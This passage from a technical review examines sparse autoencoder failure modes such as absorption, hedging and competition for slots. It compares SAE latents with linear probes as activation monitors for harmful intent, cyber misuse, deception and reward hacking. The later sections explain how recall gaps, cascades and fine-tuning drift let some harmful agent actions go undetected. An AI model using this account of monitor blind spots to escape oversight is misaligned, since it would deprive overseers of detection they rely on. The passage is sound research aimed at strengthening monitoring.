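Hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. If two features are positively correlated, a latent for one may fire weakly when the other occurs alone, which is a false alarm. In one experiment, a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, so it fires more weakly when both are present. A stronger penalty didn't fix this. In both cases, an SAE with one latent for each feature learned the correct directions.

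The test for hedging is to add latents to a trained SAE and continue training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should lose that part. Absorption wouldn't have this effect, because it changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents, trained both the extended SAE and an unextended copy for another 250 million tokens, and corrected for the change expected along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present with 65,536.

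In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute found in those links and in links to other kinds of files.

The angle between a latent's encoder row and decoder column can't rule out hedging, because hedging adds the same component to both directions and they stay aligned. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues report a median cosine similarity of 0.94 and conclude that hedging doesn't explain their results, but a high cosine similarity is better evidence against absorption than against hedging.

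### Competition for slots

Whether a latent in a Top-K SAE fires for its feature depends on what else the token contains. Suppose the SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents for each token, and a token contains three perpendicular features with strengths 9, 6 and 4. The latent for the third feature scores 4 and doesn't fire. On another token, where the strengths are 9, 3 and 4, the same latent fires with the same score.

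Here, whether a feature gets a slot depends on its strength, not its frequency, because dropping the weakest of three perpendicular features adds the least to the squared error. A rare feature with a strength of 12 would get a slot on both tokens. Rare features are at a disadvantage only if they also tend to be weak.

One can test for competition by raising k on the missed tokens without retraining the SAE. If the latent now fires at its normal strength, stronger latents had kept it out of the top k. If it still does not fire, or fires much more weakly than usual, absorption is the more likely explanation. The ranks that Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured in Top-K SAEs suggest that competition matters more when k is small.

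JumpReLU SAEs avoid direct competition between latents by giving each one its own learned cutoff. This doesn't seem to help much on average. In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found nearly identical F1 scores for JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 or 25, although BatchTopK latents do compete.

### Telling the four losses apart

The mechanisms should produce different results on the same three checks of missed cases. No published study appears to have run all three together, so the table is derived from the mechanisms and has not been tested as a procedure.

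| Loss | Where the content is | Score of the concept's latent | Effect of adding latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | In a more specific latent | Well below normal | Often makes it worse |
| Too rare for a latent | In the error | No such latent | May add one, with little change to old latents |
| Hedging | Partly in a related latent, partly in the error | No separate latent | Old latents lose part of their direction |
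| Competition for slots | In the error, on the missed tokens | Normal, but below the cutoff | No direct remedy; raising k helps |

These checks assume that the language model represents the concept separately. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that calling a merged latent an error requires a definition of what the SAE should have recovered. If the model itself uses one direction for two concepts, a latent that combines them is correct.

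Of the four losses, the phrase "common hides rare" best fits the one in which a feature is too rare to get a latent. Frequency directly determines which features get latents, and the frequent ones use up those available. Hedging also fits fairly well, because a common feature's latent can conceal a rarer feature. Absorption fits badly, because the rarer child feature's latent suppresses the more common parent's. In the fourth loss, competition for slots, strong features hide weak ones.

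### What the training objective rewards

Two papers at ICML 2026 examine whether these failures come from the training objective or only from imperfect training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *C²R* that, for two latents, both L1 and Top-K training favour absorption over the intended solution when the reconstructions are equally good. They trace this to the objective scoring each input separately, so nothing makes the SAE represent a concept with the same latent every time.

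*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* studies the objective in a simplified model with unlimited data. It finds that merging and splitting result from the objective itself, while absorption develops sequentially, as earlier latents change what is left for later ones to reconstruct. This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' proof, which compares finished solutions and does not cover how training reaches them.

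The ICML paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering which inputs contain the feature. In the absorption proof, the parent's decoder column is exactly right even when its latent does not fire on any input containing the child. Comparing decoder columns with known features would therefore not reveal these misses.

Dorrell reached the stronger conclusion that, in an optimal idealised L1 SAE, no latent fires only while another is firing. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on every labrador. Absorption and splitting both remove the conflict by making the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell found no violation among 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small, but the check excluded latents that seldom fired, so it provides little evidence about the rarest concepts.

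However, training doesn't always reach the solutions that the objective favours. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs, each on artificial data with 256 features. The merging that theory predicted for nested features never occurred, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. But the SAEs recovered only 0.42% of the features, so the absence of merging isn't encouraging. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly but used about ten times as many latents per input as there were features present. The result is probably better evidence about insufficient sparsity in those runs than about SAEs that reach a normal L0.

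### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside the next. The first level might use 128 latents, the second those 128 plus 384 more, and so on up to the full set. Training adds up the losses of all the levels, so each level has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. The inner levels tend to learn common, general concepts, while the latents added in the outer levels learn more specific ones.

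As a result, absorption increases the inner level's reconstruction error. In the running example, suppose the inner level has only the parent's latent. If that latent is inactive when the child is present, the inner level's squared error on those inputs doubles from 1 to 2, which adds 0.05 to the average loss. Absorption also reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.05λ at each of the two levels, so full absorption lowers the total loss only if λ is above 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, it lowers the loss at any λ above zero.

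In Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics at an L0 between 40 and 200. Hierarchical designs led by 30% to 40% on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. These designs reconstructed activations less accurately than Top-K and BatchTopK SAEs, and often had no advantage above an L0 of 200.

SynthSAEBench shows the same pattern on data where the true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1 among the SAEs, about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Probes trained directly on the activations reached 0.974, so the SAEs fell short even though every feature in the benchmark was a linear direction, as SAEs assume. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision, and even the best design in this comparison did not remove that trade-off.

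The other drawback is hedging, because an inner level is a narrow SAE. In the running example, it is the one-latent SAE that mixes in a quarter of the child's direction. Since absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder row and hedging adds it, *Feature Hedging* proposes balancing the two by multiplying the inner level's loss by a weight, β.

Chanin and colleagues tried this on artificial data with one parent and three children. With β at 0, which gives an ordinary SAE, the parent's latent showed absorption. When they trained the inner level without regard to the outer one, the parent's latent showed hedging. At β = 0.25 the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

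Chanin and colleagues then trained five-level SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. These did better than both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs at separating concepts, avoiding splits and detecting concepts with few latents, and still scored well on absorption. But one weight can't always balance every parent and child, since the right value depends on how often the two occur together. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but did not try it.

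Matryoshka training may also discard specific concepts sooner. In the *HiPACE* model from the previous section, where each child differs from its parent by a component of length α, an ordinary SAE keeps k children separate until λ reaches α²k/(k − 1). Zhang and colleagues argue that once an inner level has fixed a latent to the parent, each child's own component gets a latent only while λ is below α². With two children, the threshold falls from 2α² to α², so between those values a Matryoshka SAE would keep only the parent where an ordinary SAE would still separate the children. Their simulations agree with the lower threshold, but their argument is heuristic and they did not test it on a language model.

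Another problem is that repeated training runs produce different latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find a stable core of latents. After each run, they scored the innermost latents by their effect on the model's next-word predictions, kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect, and trained again with those latents' encoder rows frozen. After seven rounds, 197 latents remained, and reusing them in new SAEs improved several benchmark scores.

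This procedure is unsuitable for finding rare concepts. It scores each latent by a high percentile, such as the 99th, of the latent's effect across sampled tokens. At the 99th percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of the tokens scores zero, no matter how strong its effect is when it fires.

### Tied weights and orthogonality penalties

The absorption solution in the proof requires the parent's encoder row to differ from its decoder column. Tying the weights makes the two identical, which rules that solution out. In small artificial models, tied L1 SAEs recover both parent and child.

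However, tying doesn't prevent hedging, which affects the encoder and decoder equally. The calculation above, with its minimum at 0.24, was for a tied latent. Tying also stops the encoder from correcting for interference between overlapping features, which probably makes reconstruction worse.

Tying the weights does not always prevent absorption in a Top-K SAE either. Suppose one tied latent has the parent's direction v₁, another has the combined direction of parent and child, (v₁ + v₂)/√2, and only one slot is free. When both features are present, the latents score 1 and 1.41, so the combined latent fires and reconstructs the input perfectly. When only the parent is present, they score 1 and 0.71, so the parent's latent fires. The parent's latent therefore misses every input that contains the child. This solution depends on there being too few slots for both latents to fire, because if both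 did, the reconstruction would contain the parent's direction twice.

Orthogonality penalties act on the decoder instead. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of the squared dot products between decoder columns to the loss. A child's latent that has fully absorbed an equally strong parent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's latent, which contributes 0.5 to the sum, compared with zero without absorption.

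In practice the overlap can be much smaller. A cosine of 0.12, as between the "short" latent and the "starts with S" probe, adds only 0.014 to the penalty, which would hardly discourage such a latent. A stronger penalty could push apart concepts that overlap in the language model. *MetaSAEs* (2026) makes the related criticism that OrtSAE, a 2025 design that penalises similar decoder columns, treats all pairs alike regardless of their meaning.

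*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder row and another's decoder column. The penalty greatly reduced the number of latents that never fire, but it can't detect the form of absorption in the proof. In that case, the dot product of the parent's encoder row, v₁ − δv₂, and the child's decoder column, v₂ + δv₁, is δ − δ = 0, no matter how much the child has absorbed. Any protection against absorption in that design must come from its explicit hierarchy of latents.

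Jin and colleagues designed C²R to act across inputs. It pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the decoder, sums the squared values of each over a batch, takes the square root of each sum, and adds the two roots. The table shows the results for 100 inputs, using the frequencies from the running example and decoder columns of length 1.

| Share of the parent's direction absorbed | L1 penalty | C²R pair penalty |
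|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 7.24 |
| One third | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| All | 27.1 | 7.63 |

Full absorption minimizes the L1 penalty but maximizes the C²R penalty. The pair penalty on its own is still lower with some absorption than with none. The amount of absorption that minimizes it gets closer to zero as the child becomes rarer or weaker relative to the parent. For the median ratio that Jin and colleagues measured in their 65,536-latent SAEs, that amount would be about one tenth.

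The full C²R loss also multiplies each pair's penalty by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder columns. This pushes the columns apart but gives little weight to pairs with low similarity, such as "short" and "starts with S". Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. The condition for their theoretical guarantee held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

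### Choosing latents one after another

Ordinary SAE encoders score all latents at once. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this design for hierarchical features, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that ordinary encoders have difficulty when concepts point in similar directions.

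The subtraction reduces interference from superposition. Once the encoder has subtracted one feature, that feature can no longer raise the score of another feature with an overlapping direction.

But absorption can still occur with matching pursuit. Given the parent and combined latents from the tied-weights example, matching pursuit picks the combined latent first because it scores 1.41 and the parent latent scores 1. Subtracting the combined latent's contribution leaves nothing, so the parent latent never fires. This is a simple case of the sequential mechanism that the ICML paper describes, in which one selection changes what is left for the next.

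Matching-pursuit SAEs also did poorly at recovering and detecting the true features in SynthSAEBench, although they reconstructed activations better than any other design. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even less well. They conclude that the more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps between directions. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that a rare feature has its own latent, since a combination of unrelated latents may have produced its direction.

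### Dictionaries trained on a narrow domain

None of these designs changes how often a feature occurs, so none directly helps a feature that is too rare to get its own latent. Training on a narrower set of texts, where the feature is more common, does help. If a concept occurs on one token in a million in general text but on one in a thousand in clinical notes, giving it a latent reduces the average loss 1,000 times as much in an SAE trained on the notes. The concept also competes with fewer unrelated features for latents.

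*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), an early attempt to capture rare features, trained specialised SAEs on selected subdomains and reported that they captured more rare concepts than general-purpose SAEs did. It also used a tilted loss, which gives more weight to inputs with large errors. In the usual exponential form, with a tilt of 1, an input with a loss of 5 gets about 55 times the weight of an input with a loss of 1. This helps rare features that the SAE reconstructs badly, but it also gives more weight to inputs that are merely noisy.

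In the clinical comparison, *Resurrecting the Salmon* found that domain-specific SAEs for Gemma-2-9B left smaller errors than Gemma Scope SAEs across widths and sparsity levels. Less of the remaining error was linear, which suggests that the additional latents captured features that the general SAEs missed. However, these results measure total error, so they don't show that any particular rare concept received a latent.

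Specialisation makes an SAE less dependable on other text. When Dorrell applied the GPT-2 SAE to French and German Wikipedia and to computer code, pairs of latents violated the optimality condition they had satisfied on English text. One latent that normally detected French loan words fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired. An SAE trained only on clinical notes could fail in the same way on ordinary conversation.

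When a rare concept gains its own latent, that latent can absorb part of a more general concept. If a clinical SAE learns a latent for one unusual drug reaction, its general latent for drug reactions may stop firing on that reaction. Whoever trains the SAE also has to choose the domain in advance, so the method is less useful for a concept that nobody has thought to look for.

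## What missed cases do to a monitor built on latents

When a latent misses a case, a researcher using it to interpret a model gets a wrong explanation, while a safety team using it to raise alarms leaves harmful behaviour unreviewed. How serious this is depends on whether other detectors would also have missed those cases, and on whether the cases have something in common.

### How activation monitors work

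A monitor raises an alarm when its score at a token passes a cutoff. The score can come from one latent, several latents or the raw activation.

| Input | Score at one token | What labelled examples determine |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | f₁ | The cutoff, and sometimes the choice of latent |
| Several latents | a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b | The choice of latents, their weights and the cutoff |
| Raw activation | w · x + b | All the weights and the cutoff |

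The monitor also has to combine the scores from all the tokens in a text. A simple mean works poorly on long texts. If ten consecutive tokens in a conversation of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is only 0.005. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which in this example is 5.

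A ReLU latent fires when the dot product of its encoder row with x exceeds a constant. A single latent with a cutoff is therefore a linear classifier, and it differs from a linear probe only in that its weights come from minimizing the SAE's loss instead of from fitting labelled examples. With full absorption, the parent's latent scores 0 when the child is present, but a probe with the weights v₁ still scores 1.

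A classifier over several latents can catch an absorbed case if the absorbing latent is one of its inputs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose the inputs by ranking latents on the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples, usually keeping the top 16 or 128. This method tends to rank specific latents low because they fire on few examples. Suppose a general latent fires at 1 on 80% of the positive examples, a specific latent fires at 5 on another 1%, and neither fires on negative examples. The differences are 0.8 and 0.05, so the specific latent could easily fall outside the top 16.

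### Which monitors developers use

The monitors that AI developers have described publicly mostly use raw activations. Kramár and colleagues' work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in Gemini to detect cyber misuse. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response.

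Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems in which a probe screens traffic before a larger classifier does, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

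*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) compares seven recent monitor designs, including some from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All seven apply a linear map or a small neural network to raw activations, and none uses SAE latents. The paper's own probe, built for Reflection AI's model Beam, reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on an additional processor. Open-source tools for running probes while a model generates text are also appearing, such as the library described in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026).

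The clearest candidate for a commercial detector built on latents is at the Japanese company Rakuten, which uses interpretability methods to find personal data before passing text to other providers. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Rakuten's supplier Goodfire, mention the system but also say that classifiers on SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations. In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the company's detector for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating, uses probes on internal activations.

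### How latents compare with probes

In the broadest comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, and trained detectors on activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. They evaluated the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

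They tested whether adding classifiers over latents would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and tested it on separate data. With ample, balanced training data, they picked latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test result was slightly worse than without the latent option. Latents also gave no meaningful benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, classifiers over latents often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

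These classifiers used only the last token of each text. On a random subset of the tasks, they beat the raw-activation methods 2.2% of the time. Taking each latent's highest value over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the raw-activation methods a probe that learns how to weight the tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which promising results for SAEs disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

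The same problem affects the large comparison most favourable to latents. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their classifiers, which used the highest value of each of 1,000 latents over all tokens, beat probes on the last token's raw activation at detecting harassment, violence and incorrect factual answers. With enough training data, just ten latents gave competitive results for harassment.

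However, Tillman and Mossing did not test a raw-activation probe that learns how to weight tokens, so much of the advantage may come from using all the tokens. In two of their four tests on kinds of text not used in training, such as other languages after training on English, the classifiers over latents also generalised worse than raw probes that had similar accuracy on familiar text.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, studied harmful intent in user requests, which is closer to what a safety monitor has to detect. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with wordings absent from the training data. A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set.

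No single latent matched the probe. Combinations of five or more latents did nearly as well as the probe on familiar data but transferred less well to unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the combinations would transfer better, because they expected a few meaningful latents to pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe with thousands of weights. They also cite a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed classifiers built on latents at detecting deception.

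Absorption is probably only part of the explanation. Smith and colleagues trained another probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the raw activation. Its AUC was only 0.0018 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set. Absorbed content stays in the reconstruction, so this loss suggests that the SAE also failed to reconstruct some useful information. That would fit with *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

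Better SAEs may narrow the gap, but there is little sign of this yet. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs. The newer ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The case for latents

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that such comparisons don't test what SAEs are for. Even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than probes, because a probe can already use everything in the activation. Smith and colleagues partly agree, writing that they had become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform probes.

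Latents are useful in practice mainly because people can inspect them. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions, but the harmful ones were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for questions. They corrected the data before training the final detectors, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

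Latents can also reveal errors in the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on many ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical in a standard dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the dataset's labels. On those examples, the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. The SAE was trained without the labels, so their errors could not affect the latent's weights.

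In both cases, other methods could have found the problem. A probe also identified mislabelled sentences, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed that running a probe over ordinary text and looking at where it scores highest can reveal accidental patterns. But latents require less work once someone has trained and described them, and they can reveal several patterns at once.

Marks thinks latents are most valuable when nobody can collect data that isolates the behaviour of interest. In an earlier experiment, Marks and others used latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples that separated gender from the trait the classifier was meant to predict. Marks later acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which weakens the experiment as evidence. The argument still applies in principle to behaviours like deception, where labelled examples from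 real use are hard to get.

A recall gap is hardest to find when there are no labelled cases, which is also when latents have their clearest advantage over probes. A team without labels can estimate precision by reading the texts on which a latent fires and judging whether the alarms are correct. But measuring recall requires known cases of the behaviour, including those on which the latent does not fire, so the latent's recall may be unknown.

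### Random misses and recall gaps

Kantamneni and colleagues found a recall gap in a latent described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. They did not establish whether another latent had absorbed the concept. Either way, a detector built on this latent alone would miss the French phrase however often it appeared.

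Consistently missing one kind of harmful action is worse than missing the same number of actions at random, because an AI agent may repeat the kind that is missed. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harmful actions, and an agent takes the same kind of harmful action five times. If the first monitor's misses are independent, it misses all five with a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The second monitor misses all five if they are of the one kind it can't catch, which makes up 10% of harmful actions. If 10% of agents repeat that kind, then among 100,000 agents the first monitor would completely miss about one and the second about 10,000.

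Real monitors usually fall between these extremes. If a monitor misses 1% of the actions of half the agents and 19% of those of the other half, its average miss rate is still 10%. But it misses all five actions for about one agent in 8,000, which is 12 times as often as if it missed every action independently at a 10% rate. The average recall doesn't determine how many agents escape detection entirely.

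A second-stage reviewer may not catch the cases a latent misses. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two cutoffs on a probe's score. The system lets a text through if it scores below the lower cutoff, flags it if it scores above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of texts to the language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars. The cascade works well for borderline cases, but if a latent replaces the probe and doesn't fire on a harmful text, that text scores zero, like most harmless texts, and never reaches the language model.

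Probes have recall gaps too, usually because of their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones. Alfano and colleagues' probe had an overall recall of 93.1% on harmful passages at its more sensitive setting. At the stricter setting, it caught 92.1% of harmful conversations from a synthetic test campaign but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. A team can correct a probe by training it on labelled examples of the kind it missed, but collecting more labels doesn't change an SAE's latents.

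### Why testing overlooks gaps

A test set can, by chance, contain no cases from a recall gap. If 2% of true cases fall in the gap, a random test set of 100 true cases has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The table gives the probability for other sizes.

| Share of true cases in the gap | 100 true cases tested | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
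| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The test set needs about 3 divided by the gap's share of true cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one case from the gap. That is roughly 150 true cases for a gap of 2% and 3,000 for a gap of 0.1%. Tillman and Mossing's harassment test set had 149 positive examples, so it would probably have included a case from a 2% gap, but it had a 47% chance of including none from a 0.5% gap.

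One test case from a gap is not enough to identify it, because a single miss looks like any other error. Suppose a monitor misses every case in a gap that covers 2% of true cases and catches 90% of the rest. Its overall recall is 88.2%, compared with 90% without the gap. On 100 true cases, chance alone typically moves the measured recall by about 3 percentage points, more than the 1.8-point difference. A test set would need about 460 true cases to have a 95% chance of including at least five from the gap, enough to notice a pattern.

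Summary scores can also hide a gap. Suppose a latent never fires on negative examples and fires on all positive examples except the 2% in the gap. The positive examples in the gap tie with the negative ones, and each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. A latent can therefore have an almost perfect AUC and still miss every case of one kind. Likewise, a probe with an AUC of 0.999 could still have a gap of 0.2%.

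All these calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the monitor will be used on. If the test set leaves out a kind of case, making it larger doesn't help. A million English sentences would not have exposed the living-room latent's failure on French. The same problem arises when the test set excludes cases that are hard to label. Alfano and colleagues labelled a passage only when every branch of their review procedure agreed on whether it was harmful, and they left the rest out of both training and testing. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves the probe's recall on ambiguous passages unknown.

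### Changes after fine-tuning

A test result can also go out of date, since developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on new data). In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes which latents fire. They trained SAEs on six base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and applied them to the chat versions of the same models. The reconstructions were only about 7% to 9% worse, so the SAEs still appeared to work.

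The latents that fired had nevertheless changed. Galichin and colleagues ran both versions on identical text and looked at the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens whose activations differed most. They divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either, and got ratios between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE activated 100 latents per token, so only about 18 to 67 were the same in both versions.

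They also looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that responded more strongly to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. Only five latents were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. A team that had chosen its latents using the base model would have missed most of the ones that best indicated harmful instructions in the chat model. Prompt format may account for part of the difference, because the chat model's activations came from the end of a chat template and the base model's from a line break.

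Retraining the SAE can help. When Smith and colleagues continued training their SAEs on chat data, the best single latent became significantly better at detecting harmful intent, though it was still worse than a linear probe. Fine-tuning could also make a probe's weights out of date, and none of these studies measured whether probes or latents deteriorate faster.

Other changes to a model may matter less. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half the weights in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B to zero to reduce the compute needed to run them. The original SAEs still worked almost as well as SAEs trained on the compressed models, and in Gemma-2-2B the absorption scores were similar. But these results are averages, and Galichin and colleagues' latents changed greatly even though average reconstruction was good. After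 any substantial change to a model, a safety team would need to remeasure its monitor's recall on labelled cases from the new version.

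## Whether absorption is a kind of masking

A masked drug and an absorbed latent both fail to show something that the data contain. If the likeness goes deeper than that, people who rely on latents could borrow methods that drug-safety analysts have been refining since 2001. The case for borrowing them can be set out in four steps, where "readout" means a disproportionality ratio for a drug and an activation value for a latent:

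1. The evidence is present, but the readout doesn't show it.
2. Another item, which shares the event (for drugs) or the direction (for latents), causes the silence.
3. Removing that item restores the readout.
4. Methods for unmasking drugs should therefore also recover what absorption hides.

The formulas for the two failures are enough to check each step.

### Checking the premises

Premise 1 is true of both failures, although the evidence is in different places. In the example from *An Experimental Investigation of Masking*, all 500 reports of the event with drug A are in the database under drug A's name, so anyone who reads that drug's reports will find them. On the token "short", the activation contains the "starts with S" direction and a probe detects it, but the "starts with S" latent has a value of zero, so someone who reads every text on which that latent fires will never see the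 token.

Masking inflates the expected count without changing the observed count, while absorption lowers the observed count. A closer parallel to absorption in drug safety would be a coding problem in which a database files some reports only under a drug's brand name, so a search for its generic name misses them.

Premise 2 holds fully for masking. Maignen and colleagues define a masker as a product that is disproportionately reported for the event, and the masking ratio measures its effect exactly. Absorbing latents meet the same condition, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs, the child's ratio with it is 1/0.25, or 4, the highest possible at that frequency.

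In absorption, the parent's latent is inactive because its own encoder row subtracts the child's direction, not because the child's latent suppresses it. A ReLU SAE calculates each latent separately from the activation, so the value of the "short" latent has no effect on the value of the "starts with S" latent. The child's latent plays a role only through training, where it made up for the reconstruction error that the subtraction would otherwise have added. The ablations by Chanin and colleagues are consistent with this, because they showed that the "short" latent carries the first-letter information, not that it suppresses another latent.

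Premise 3 fails for a trained SAE because deleting the "short" latent does not change the other latent's encoder row, so that latent stays inactive. By contrast, deleting drug B's reports changes the expected count because the analyst recalculates it from the remaining reports.

Without premise 3, the conclusion doesn't follow. It could still be true of particular methods, since some, such as negative controls, don't depend on removing anything. But each method would need its own justification.

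### How the two failures differ

A masker has little effect unless it accounts for a large share of the event's reports, as statins did for rhabdomyolysis. An absorbing latent is usually rarer and more specific than the latent that fails to fire, and its share of the cases hardly matters. Suppose a child feature makes up 0.1% of its parent's cases. As a masker, it would have a negligible masking ratio of about 1.001, but with full absorption, the parent's latent fires on none of those cases.

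Masking also distorts comparisons across the whole database. It lowers every other drug's ratio for the event by about the same factor, so the drugs keep their order and a lower threshold recovers the hidden ones. Absorption changes which latents fire on individual inputs. The "starts with S" latent fires normally on most S words but not at all on "short". No cutoff can separate "short" from the many words that don't start with S, because they all score zero. A lower cutoff helps only when absorption is partial and the latent still fires weakly.

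Scale also affects masking and absorption differently. The removal rules that Wang and colleagues tried revealed few new SDRs, which they link to the size and diversity of the FDA database. With thousands of drugs, few events have a single dominant drug. Absorption, by contrast, tends to grow with the number of latents, as it did in the Top-K SAEs described earlier.

This comparison is not exact, because a larger database has more reports while a wider SAE has more categories. The equivalent of a wider SAE would be a finer drug dictionary, with an entry for every brand and dose, and a rule that each report use as few entries as possible. Under that rule, the general entries would lose reports as the dictionary grew, much as general latents do.

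Finally, masking is a by-product of how reports are counted, so an analyst who deletes a masker's reports doesn't have to worry that the masking will return. But training rewards absorption because it lowers the sparsity penalty, so an SAE retrained on the same data with the same loss may well absorb the feature again.

Absorption fairly closely resembles a side effect of lasso regression, one of the corrections for masking in drug safety. Encoding an activation resembles a lasso regression in which the activation is the outcome, the decoder columns are the predictors and the latent values are the coefficients. When two drugs often appear on the same reports, the lasso may attribute the whole effect to one and set the other's coefficient to zero. Similarly, if one decoder column already contains both "short" and "starts with S", the sparsest description of the token "short" uses that column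 alone. Chanin and colleagues write that specific latents "steal credit" from general ones, which fits this side effect better than it fits masking. The analogy is imperfect because an SAE also learns its predictors, while the drugs on a report are given.

### Masking in the choice of latents

Masking in the strict sense can occur before a monitor is running, when a safety team decides which latents to use. Suppose the team has 100,000 model transcripts, and reviewers have flagged 1,000 of them for harmful behaviour. The team looks for latents that fire unusually often in the flagged transcripts. Each transcript corresponds to a report, each latent to a drug, and the flag to the event. The numbers are invented, and latents A and B never fire in the same transcript.

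| | Flagged transcripts | All transcripts | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A fires | 9 | 500 | 1.80% |
| Latent B fires | 600 | 5,000 | 12.00% |
| All transcripts | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.00% |
| Transcripts without latent B | 400 | 95,000 | 0.42% |

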